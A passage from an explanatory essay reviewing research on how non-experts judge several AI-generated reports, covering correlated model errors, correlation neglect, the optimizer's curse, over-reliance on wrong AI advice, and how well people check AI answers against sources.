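where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items. Kohli found φ = 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Five were already worth 1.96. By the same formula, an unlimited number of models with this correlation would never be worth more than about 2.6.

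When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for independent models of the same accuracy. The majority answer was right on 72 per cent of all items, but would have been right on about 94 per cent if the models had been independent. The best model alone was right on 71.8 per cent, and in two other data sets the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

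Kohli takes this as a case against large panels, but the councillor doesn't know which model is best. The nine models averaged about 67.5 per cent, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a model chosen at random. The overlap may also come partly from how the method defines an error. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and if all nine models read a sentence more strictly than most people do, the method counts nine errors. However, Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes when the models had a different task, choosing the better of two AI responses.

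A panel can also be less reliable because its members differ widely in accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal specialists had reviewed. The best model answered 90.5 per cent correctly and the weakest 57.7 per cent, but an equal vote would give both the same weight.

Kohli's figure of 2.18 votes allows a rough estimate of how reliable the councillor's tally is. If the nine verdicts for a filter were independent, the six-to-three majority for carbon would have a 93 per cent probability of being right. If the nine are only as informative as 2.18 independent ones, a crude correction is to shrink the three-vote margin in the same proportion, to 0.73. The odds are then (0.7/0.3)^0.73, or about 1.9 to 1, a probability of 65 per cent. That is slightly less than the 70 per cent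 she would have given a single report before reading any others.

Reports might overlap more or less than this, because both measurements of overlap come from short questions, not researched reports. Research could reduce the overlap, since an agent can correct a mistaken memory by looking something up, and different agents may find different pages. But it could also increase the overlap if they all find the page that ranks first. Nobody seems to have measured how often full reports from different systems reach the same wrong conclusion.

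### Counting repeats as separate evidence

This matters mainly because readers often fail to discount repeated evidence. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) had people estimate an unknown number from several messages. Participants knew how the messages were generated, and in one condition some messages were the average of a new signal and one the participant had already seen.

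Suppose the first source says 100. Three others each observed 60 but report 80, the average of their own figure and the first. The four messages average 85, but the four observations behind them average 70. Participants could undo the averaging with simple arithmetic, but many didn't, and so gave the first source's figure too much weight. Sasahara and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas in which both individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

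In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) found a similar failure with news articles. People were about as confident in a claim when several articles all relied on one source as when the articles relied on different ones. This can be reasonable, since four journalists separately choosing to quote the same economist is some evidence that the economist is worth quoting. Four runs of the same agent citing the same page is much weaker evidence for the page if they all found it at the top of the same search engine's results.

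People make the same mistake with AI-written text. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages of up to 180 words. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. Passages with the same answer were paraphrases of each other, so a second one added no new information. One participant who saw two passages for Germany and one for the United Kingdom explained, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

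Of the people whose first answer differed from the one in the passages, 14 out of 15 switched after reading one passage, and 19 out of 21 switched after reading three that agreed. One passage was enough to persuade nearly everyone, so two more could add little. When three passages split two to one, 70 per cent of the people who had first disagreed with the majority switched to its answer. They did so about equally often when the majority was right (27 of 38) and when it was wrong (11 of 16).

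Disagreement between the passages made people trust the AI less, but its effect on understanding is less clear. Average comprehension scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed. After adjusting for factors such as how many passages were correct, Lee and colleagues found that disagreement was associated with better comprehension among people who read two passages, but not among those who read three. Some participants said the conflict had made them read more carefully. The comprehension score also depended partly on naming the right country, so it doesn't measure understanding alone. All of these results come from one trivia question, with an error that the experimenters chose.

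Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, studied how agreement among AI agents affects people over time. In group chats with three GPT-4o agents, 127 participants discussed one factual statement and one question of values. They gave their opinion and their confidence at the start and after each of four rounds. In one group, all three agents argued against the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed. The third group started with that same split, but a second agent switched to opposing the participant in the third round, and the last agent switched in the fourth.

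On the factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest when all three agents opposed them, and their confidence also rose quickly. When the agents changed sides gradually, confidence rose later, but by the end it was clearly higher than in the group with a single dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when the information hasn't changed. That is plausible, but they describe no condition that held the content of the messages fixed. People facing three opponents also read more opposing arguments than those facing one, so agreement may not have been the only cause.

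Agreement among the agents could also make them less persuasive. Some participants thought the agents sounded scripted and suspected them of working together, so they kept their first opinion. Others dismissed the agents on their own side as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. The councillor might become suspicious too if the fourth report used the same phrases as the first three. But research agents can word each report differently and cite different pages, so she may have little reason to suspect that the reports share a mistake.

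### Panels of three and five

Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment is the most direct test of adding advisers. Three AIs improved people's judgement compared with one, from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent correct on the income predictions and from a median of 64 to 68 per cent on the dating predictions. The number of AIs made no clear difference when people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

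Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from five advisers. The advisers were also unusually similar. They were all decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. Tsuchiya and Baba trained them on the same 500 cases, and GPT-4o wrote all their explanations. The advisers' mistakes probably overlapped, so they are a fair stand-in for several reports from one system but not for reports based on separate evidence.

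Whether the advisers agreed mattered more. The table gives the results for people who saw five AIs in the income task. Confidence is on a scale from 0 to 6.

| How the five AIs divided | Switched to the majority after disagreeing with it | Kept their own right answer when the majority was wrong | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 20% | 4.16 to 4.59 |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 51% | 3.65 to 3.87 |
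| 3 to 2 | 30% | 68% | 3.79 to 3.17 |

Following a unanimous panel was usually sensible because such panels were highly accurate. But when all five were wrong, people who had started with the right answer gave it up four times out of five. A single dissenter seems to have helped some people keep the right answer, though the difference between the first two rows isn't statistically clear in this task. In all three tasks, people became more accurate after seeing a panel split four to one, but not after a three-to-two split. Some participants described pressure from repetition, including one who wrote, "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring."

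People lose confidence when a panel is divided, even though, by Sasahara and colleagues' formula, larger, more accurate panels are divided more often. With four independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, at least two take each side on 26 per cent of questions, and the majority is right 78 per cent of the time if a coin toss settles ties. With 14 such advisers, at least two take each side on 95 per cent of questions, and the majority is right 94 per cent of the time.

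Correlated errors make a panel look more united. When Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisers, the share of questions with a visible split fell from 95 per cent to 82.5 per cent with mildly correlated errors and 63 per cent with more strongly correlated ones. All 14 were wrong together on about one question in 2,000 with the mild correlation and one in 66 with the stronger one, whereas with independent errors this would happen on about one in 20 million. The reader can't tell from the verdicts alone whether all the advisers are wrong together, and Tsuchiya and Baba's results suggest that she will feel surest of herself when they are.

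Sasahara and colleagues propose using this as a warning sign. If a panel splits much less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would, its members probably share errors. The test requires many questions and a good estimate of the advisers' accuracy, so it is more useful to a company that runs such panels than to the councillor, who has only one question. Her split of six, three and one shows that the ten reports are not all copies of a single draw, but the six that favour carbon could still all be based on one brochure.

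### Picking the best-looking report

Instead of counting, the councillor could read all ten reports and follow the one that seems best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem with this. The option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates were unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high, and usually it does so for both reasons.

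Suppose each report's apparent quality is its true quality plus an error, with both qualities measured in standard deviations of true quality. If r is the correlation between apparent and true quality, the errors widen the standard deviation of apparent quality to 1/r. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On average, the best-looking of ten reports therefore looks 1.54/r better than the mean, and its true quality is 1.54 × r above the mean.

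If her ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the reports' actual quality, the report she picks looks 3.1 standard deviations better than average but is 0.77 better. With a correlation of 0.87, it looks 1.78 better and is 1.33 better. In both cases she does better than she would by picking at random, but by less than it seems, and the gap is larger the worse she is at judging reports.

More reports widen the gap too. These are the figures for a correlation of 0.5:

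| Number of reports | How much better than average the chosen one looks | How much better it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 |

Going from ten reports to 100 raises the true quality of her choice by about half a standard deviation, but its apparent quality by almost two.

Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate back towards the average before acting on it. In this example, the right factor is r², so a reader with a correlation of 0.5 should believe only a quarter of the best report's apparent lead. To apply this correction, she must know how well she judges reports, and a non-expert who never learns which reports were right has little chance of finding out.

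The calculation also assumes that each report's true quality varies independently of the others'. Reports from one system share much of their quality because the same model wrote them all. Suppose half of the variation in true quality is shared by all ten, and her errors in judging them are as large as before. The best-looking report would look almost as impressive as before, at 2.9 standard deviations above the others' average level, but it would actually be only 0.41 better instead of 0.77. Picking the best of ten reports from one system would then gain her about half as much as picking the best of ten unrelated ones.

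## Whether readers can tell when the reports are wrong

Researchers have tested whether people know how well they judge AI advice by giving them wrong advice. In most of these experiments, people usually followed it, and their confidence was a poor indication of whether they had made a mistake. The advice came as short answers or chats, not full reports.

### Giving up "I don't know"

The councillor's tenth report called for a fuller water test first, so to act on it she would have to suspend judgement. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people rarely do this once an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The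 researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so the AI, a fairly weak model, got nearly all of them wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it. The second experiment replaced the live AI with recorded wrong answers, and the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The other three experiments also tested whether money made people more careful. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

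| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fifth experiment the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, which made little difference.

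People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given the AI's wrong answer where they would otherwise have found the right one. They were also much more confident. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence in the third experiment was 30 without AI and 76 with it. Among people paid for accuracy, it was 38 without AI and 74 with it.

When people had the AI, paying them made them consult it somewhat less and get more answers right. But the difference in how often people with and without AI declined to answer stayed about as large as before. Under the payment rule, answering made sense only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. The averages in the fourth experiment imply that people with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and people without it lost about 3 cents.

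Many of the participants may have behaved reasonably by the strategy-graded standard that Fok describes, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the advice cannot be sensible delegation because it was almost always wrong. The participants didn't know that, and nobody told them after each question whether they had been right. Someone whose AI usually gives good answers has reason to expect another good answer.

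The experiments show what happens when the AI's advice is wrong, but they don't measure how often it is wrong. If an AI is right nine times out of ten, people who replace ten "I don't know" answers with the AI's answers gain nine right answers and one wrong one. In these experiments, almost all the answers people gained were wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried three stronger models, which were often right about five of the six films but all failed on the sixth.

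The councillor's reports also disagree with each other, whereas these participants saw one answer at a time. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that conflicting search results give people a reason to pause, which a single decisive answer removes. Reports split six to three might therefore leave her more willing to wait for the water test than one confident report would, but none of the five experiments tested this.

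### Following a wrong answer

Anyone who thinks about a puzzle for long enough can discover that an answer is wrong, whereas film trivia gives people almost nothing to reason with. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Some of the 359 people in the first experiment could ask a chatbot for help, and it gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

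People without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71 per cent when it was set to give the right answer and 32 per cent when it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on only about half the puzzles, so its effect on those must have been about twice as large. When they consulted it, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

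The 80 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of first, and people working alone missed more than half of the puzzles. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm. At these rates, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy if it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time, so readers who are poor at spotting wrong answers can still gain from a mostly accurate AI.

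A non-expert's confidence may still rise too far. People with the chatbot were 77 per cent confident on average but solved only about 51 per cent of the puzzles, since about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. They were overconfident by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people working alone, who were 65 per cent confident on average. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not clearly less confident.

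In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These people rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. Pay and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone, but didn't reduce how far their scores fell when the chatbot was set to be wrong. They solved 64 per cent unaided and 46 per cent with the wrong chatbot, a loss of 19 points. The control group lost 12 points, falling from 42 to 31 per cent. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

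Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer uncritically "cognitive surrender". Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes their broader theory, in which AI is a third mode of thinking alongside intuition and deliberation. The experiments are relevant here whether or not that theory is right, because a non-expert who accepts a wrong report is making a mistake whatever we call it.

### Judging one's own score

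People who can't spot each wrong answer also seem to underestimate how many of their answers are wrong. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, people overestimated their AI-assisted scores by about 4 points out of 20. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second study by the same researchers, in which 452 people worked either with AI or alone. People with AI still overestimated their scores, even though the researchers promised a bonus for correct estimates.

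Among people working alone, the weakest performers overestimated themselves most, but with AI, strong and weak performers overestimated themselves by similar amounts. Koch suggests this happens because people normally judge their ability partly by what they produce, and AI lets a novice produce work that looks like an expert's. In the first study, people with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately.

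Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps people notice its mistakes. They gave 559 people ten logic problems, chosen so that the AI solved exactly five. One group saw only the AI's answer, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning before deciding whether to reveal the answer.

| What people saw | Problems solved | Their own estimate | Overestimate |
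|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.2 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Summary of the reasoning and the answer | 6.1 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| Full reasoning, then the answer on request | 5.5 | 7.9 | 2.4 |

All three groups beat the AI, so people corrected some of its mistakes. But their estimates of their own scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores. When they rated their confidence in individual answers, they rated right answers only 5 to 7 points higher than wrong ones on average.

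Average confidence per answer was between 81 and 83 per cent whether people saw the AI's answer alone, a summary of its reasoning or the full reasoning. Those who saw the full reasoning were the most overconfident because they solved fewer problems but were about as confident as the others. The reasoning itself may not have caused their lower scores, because it came from a different, openly available model and only that group had to click to see the answer. Compared with bare answers from the same model, the summaries made people trust the AI more but didn't make them more accurate.

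### Learning from feedback

One way to find out how far to trust an AI is to use it repeatedly and see how often it is right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people do this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Some participants were told the right answer after every conversation, and others were never told.

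The table gives the share of people who ended the fifth conversation agreeing with the adviser.

| Subject of the fifth conversation | Feedback | Adviser helpful so far | Adviser unhelpful so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer the person was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| An answer the person was unsure of | No | 90% | 89% |
| A right answer the person was sure of | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| A right answer the person was sure of | No | 38% | 48% |

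People learned to trust the helpful adviser more when they got feedback. Without feedback, they trusted an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as much as one that had been right four times in a row. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance.

In the last two rows, the adviser's fifth piece of advice was always wrong. People had been 95 per cent confident, on average, in the right answer it talked them out of. The 67 per cent figure is the share of people who gave up a right answer because an adviser with a perfect record until then argued against it. Feedback protected people from the bad adviser but made them more vulnerable to the good one's first mistake. That trade-off can still be worthwhile when mistakes are rare.

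People were willing to trust the AI before they had evidence that it was reliable. In the first experiment, when the helpful adviser disagreed with people, it persuaded them 80 per cent of the time in the first conversation and 95 per cent in the fourth. For the unhelpful adviser, the figure fell from 56 to 35 per cent as people received feedback. Without feedback, repeated use produced no consistent change.

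The final experiment compared the AI with human advisers. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with the humans 65 per cent. A good record made only the AI more persuasive. In the fifth conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90 per cent of the people who disagreed with it, while one that had been right half the time persuaded 55 per cent. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent.

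These humans were other participants with no special knowledge, and the experimenters often told them to argue against their own answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. The result therefore doesn't show that the councillor would trust a report over a water engineer. Jones and colleagues didn't tell participants whether the adviser was a person or an AI, but 94 per cent of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly, so the label alone didn't determine the result.

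### Whether the truth is more persuasive

If true claims persuaded people more often than false ones, the councillor could do fairly well without any feedback. Jones and colleagues found that true claims had this advantage, but it depended on how confident people already were. In the fifth conversation, human advisers persuaded 65 per cent of people when they argued for the truth and 33 per cent when they argued for a falsehood. The AI persuaded 78 per cent and 63 per cent respectively, a difference that might be due to chance.

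When the researchers pooled the experiments, they estimated that among people who were 50 per cent confident in their first answer, the AI was only about 1 percentage point more likely to persuade when it was right than when it was wrong. Among people who were 90 per cent confident, the difference was about 17 points. Nearly all of that difference came from people whose first answer was right and who were hard to talk out of it. They presumably knew something that conflicted with the AI's argument. The councillor has no such knowledge of resin, so a wrong report about it may persuade her almost as easily as a right one.

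The wrong arguments contained mistakes that people could have noticed. AI advisers made false statements in 94 per cent of the conversations in which they argued for a falsehood, compared with 7 per cent when they argued for the truth. Conversation, which a finished report doesn't allow, sometimes helped to expose the problem. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day until day ten, so it must be half its final size on day nine. When the AI had to argue for day five, it gave up that position in 54 per cent of conversations.

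### Why reports rarely come with feedback

In the experiments, the right answer appeared a minute or two after the advice. Jones and colleagues point out that this is unusual. People tend to ask an AI about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting its mistakes. The results of financial or dietary advice can take years to appear, and a business may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the advice. Some historical and political questions never get a definite answer.

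Learning how reliable an adviser is can take a long time, even when each result is quick and clear. The advisers in the experiments were easy to tell apart because one was always right and the other always wrong. Suppose the councillor wants to know whether an AI system is right 90 or 60 per cent of the time, and at first thinks both equally likely. Each right report multiplies the odds in favour of 90 per cent by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. A town might take a century to choose five water plants, and if four of the five reports turned out right, the odds would be 1.5⁴ × 0.25, or about 1.3 to 1, which is close to the even odds she started with.

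She could look for indirect feedback instead, since she would notice if a report got her town's population or the age of its pipes wrong. Jones and colleagues found that people do pick up such signals but may not use them later. Without feedback, when people felt sure of their answer, the helpful adviser changed their minds 83 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 53 per cent. But on questions they were unsure of, the two advisers were equally persuasive. Afterwards, people rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often, though only by one point on a seven-point scale. So a councillor who catches a mistake about her own town may still trust the same report about resin, even though the mistake is a good reason to doubt it.

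### When people give AI too little weight

Other experiments give a more favourable picture of people's confidence, or suggest that people trust AI too little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), just over 200 people made decisions with AI advice. Explanations did not change their confidence, and they were more confident when the advice was right than when it was wrong. The difference was real but small, about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale. People may detect bad advice slightly better than chance, but a difference that small would hardly help the councillor decide whether to sign a contract.

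*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides stronger contrary evidence. In the study, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false. Each statement appeared with an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers made sure the estimates were well calibrated and explained this to participants. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each right answer and saw the correct answer after each statement.

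Participants judged 73.5 per cent of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3 per cent they would have scored by always following the AI. When the AI was completely unsure, they were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the AI was confident, they did worse than it did because they overruled it too often. In a second stage with new participants, those who saw the AI's estimate for every statement scored 72.3 per cent. The score rose to 74.9 per cent when the AI decided the cases where it was fairly confident and people decided the rest with its help.

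Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people gave the AI's estimate, taken by itself, about the right weight but trusted their own information too much. Of the statements people called certainly false, 29 per cent were true, and 16 per cent of those they called certainly true were false. Feedback and pay didn't prevent this overconfidence. An earlier study instead attributed the problem to people's lack of confidence in the AI, so the cause may vary by task.

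### Reconciling the results

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers chose how often the AI was right. Someone who follows an AI's advice 75 per cent of the time, whatever its quality, relies on it too little if it is right 95 per cent of the time and far too much if it is right 5 per cent of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues used advice that was nearly always wrong, so their participants could hardly have relied on it too little. Agarwal and colleagues found too little reliance where the AI was confident and usually right. But the AI's accuracy can't fully explain the difference, because Agarwal's participants knew how reliable each estimate was and still overruled the AI too often.

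The format of the advice probably matters too. Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw only a probability, which came with no reasons and made clear that it could be wrong. Jones and colleagues tested a similar difference directly by replacing some of the conversations with a single line stating the adviser's answer. When the adviser was wrong and people were sure of their own right answer, the line persuaded 17 per cent of them, while the conversation persuaded 42 per cent. Reports give arguments, as the conversations did, so people may resist them less than they resist a number.

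Yet the film questions show that people will also accept a short answer with little argument behind it, probably because they had no information of their own to compare it with. Agarwal and colleagues' participants, by contrast, said they had used outside sources for 64 per cent of the statements, so they usually had information of their own, which they could overrate. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, too, people who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade. Knowledge protects people from wrong advice, but feeling sure that they already know the answer also makes them reject correct advice.

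Having an opinion already may add to this resistance. Marcoccia and colleagues note that in older research people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, although moving further would have made them more accurate. But people can also give AI too little weight without committing to a view first. Agarwal and colleagues' participants did this even though they saw the AI's estimate together with the statement, before forming their own view.

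Trust in the AI also varies between people. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that, in a fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI more tended to follow it more and to use the underlying evidence less. Given the same ten reports, one councillor could therefore accept a wrong report while another dismisses a correct one.

The same councillor could make both mistakes with a single report. She knows nothing about the chemistry of resin, so she will probably believe what she reads about it. She already has views on whether the town can afford the plant, so she may dismiss a correct warning about the cost. Having ten reports could make the second mistake harder to notice. If she preferred the resin from the start, she can cite the three reports that support it and believe she is following the AI's advice.

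## Whether non-experts correct errors when they check

A councillor who can't tell from reading a report whether it is right can still look up its claims, but she may not bother, or she may look and miss the error. Most of the studies reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* measured only whether people relied on inaccurate AI answers, so they can't show whether someone who accepted a wrong answer had failed to check it or had checked it badly. A few experiments can distinguish the two, and one of them required every participant to check.

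### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 questions on the same four subjects as in their chatbot experiment: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and people couldn't find the right one just by searching for the question's exact wording. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read a long answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without ChatGPT or similar tools, and estimated again. Their position was closer to the councillor's than in most experiments, because they had a long answer, little knowledge of the subject and enough time to look things up.

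GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75 per cent. After about 16 hours of research each, participants finished with 73 or 74 per cent correct, depending on their group. They would have scored slightly higher on average by copying the model's answers.

Between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing their research, participants roughly doubled the odds they gave to the right answer. But GPT-4 was usually right, so they would also have moved towards the right answer on average if they had simply become more confident in whatever it wrote. That seems to be much of what happened, since research raised their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. It raised their confidence less in wrong answers than in right ones, though, so they did distinguish between the two to some extent.

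GPT-4 also gave half of the participants six questions to look into for each answer. This guidance didn't improve scores, which were 73 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Guidance left people about as willing to believe GPT-4's wrong answers but slightly less willing to believe its right ones.

The guidance was not very good. Experts judged that only 39 per cent of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Someone who divided 20 minutes equally among the six suggestions for a question would have spent about eight minutes on useful ones. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the experts approved of only 55 per cent.

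GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably answer more accurately and write better guidance, so the result is out of date as a measure of how accurate people are with AI. It is still good evidence that a non-expert can research a wrong answer for 20 minutes and become more convinced of it.

### When a search finds nothing

Participants' comments suggest how this happened. One participant, who became more confident in a wrong answer, had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another could not make sense of a legal question even after researching it and "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

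Finding no errors is a reason to be more confident in an answer, but how much more depends on how likely the check was to find an error. Suppose an answer about surgery has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and that checking never casts doubt on a right answer. A surgeon who would find 90 per cent of errors, and finds none, should raise that probability to 97 per cent. A non-expert who would find only 10 per cent of errors, and also finds none, should raise it to 77 per cent. If she feels as reassured as the surgeon, she is overconfident, because her check would have missed most errors.

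So a reader can reasonably become more confident in a particular answer that turns out to be wrong, but a rise in average confidence across all the wrong answers is much harder to justify. Suppose she starts out 75 per cent confident in each answer and would find 30 per cent of errors. Out of 100 wrong answers, she should reject 30 outright and become 81 per cent confident in the other 70, so her average confidence should fall to 57 per cent. In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose. There were only 12 wrong answers, so a few topics on which the web is misleading could have contributed to the rise.

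Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. They suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. Most details in a wrong report may be true, so its reader has many chances to find such support. If a report recommends the resin and cites a pilot study, the councillor can look up the study, see that it exists and that the resin performed well, and feel reassured. She may not notice that the study used much cleaner water than her town's. Searching for plants where the resin had failed would test the recommendation more rigorously, but she would have to think of doing that herself.

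### Documents, passages and explanations

Recchia's participants had to find the evidence as well as judge it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check answers when they are given the evidence. They used AI to extract facts from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place, what it found and what it recommended. They then altered some of the answers so that about 30 per cent of those people saw were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators cut attacks on birds' nests from 53 to 22 per cent, and the false answer gave a different finding with equally precise figures.

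The 162 participants, who were members of the public, had to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. A third could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's averages and the known share of wrong answers.

| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements that were right | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
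|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with AI explanations clearly caught fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups. Yet these people were just as confident in their judgements and worked fastest, so anyone who measured only speed and confidence could conclude that explanations were the best aid.

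Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to write an explanation justifying the answer. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. The experiment therefore tested something close to an advocate that participants believed was a checker, and an AI instructed to look for errors might have done better. Participants who saw the explanations did not trust them more than other participants trusted the passages or the articles. But they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group.

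People given passages took over a quarter less time than people given full articles, and they missed no more errors. But by the same calculation, they accepted only about 84 per cent of the right answers, compared with 91 per cent for people with full articles and 98 per cent for people with explanations. The three groups may therefore have differed mainly in how readily they accepted an answer, and much less in how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

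Which group did best depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, those with explanations would judge 95 per cent of answers correctly and those with passages only 84 per cent. In practice, people would probably accept a better AI's answers more readily. For the councillor, missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. If she wrongly doubts the resin price, she can ask for another quote, but if she misses a real mistake, the town may build the wrong plant.

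The differences between the groups also depended on the kind of answer. For simple facts, such as the location of a study, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did clearly better than those with explanations and somewhat better than those with passages, though the second difference could be chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on. A passage could therefore be enough for the councillor to check the price of replacement resin, but she might need the whole pilot study to judge whether it supports buying the resin. The study would also be harder for her to read than the articles were for Irons's participants, because those were written for the general public.

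### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of explanations and links to sources. They showed 308 people answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, had two possible answers. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people had got right in a pilot. Each participant answered eight questions, and Theta's answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

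| What came with the AI's answer | People who followed it when it was right | People who followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow its right answers and less likely to follow its wrong ones. Even with sources, more than two thirds of people followed a wrong answer. People followed wrong answers this often partly because the correct answers were surprising, so Theta's wrong answer was often the one they would have guessed.

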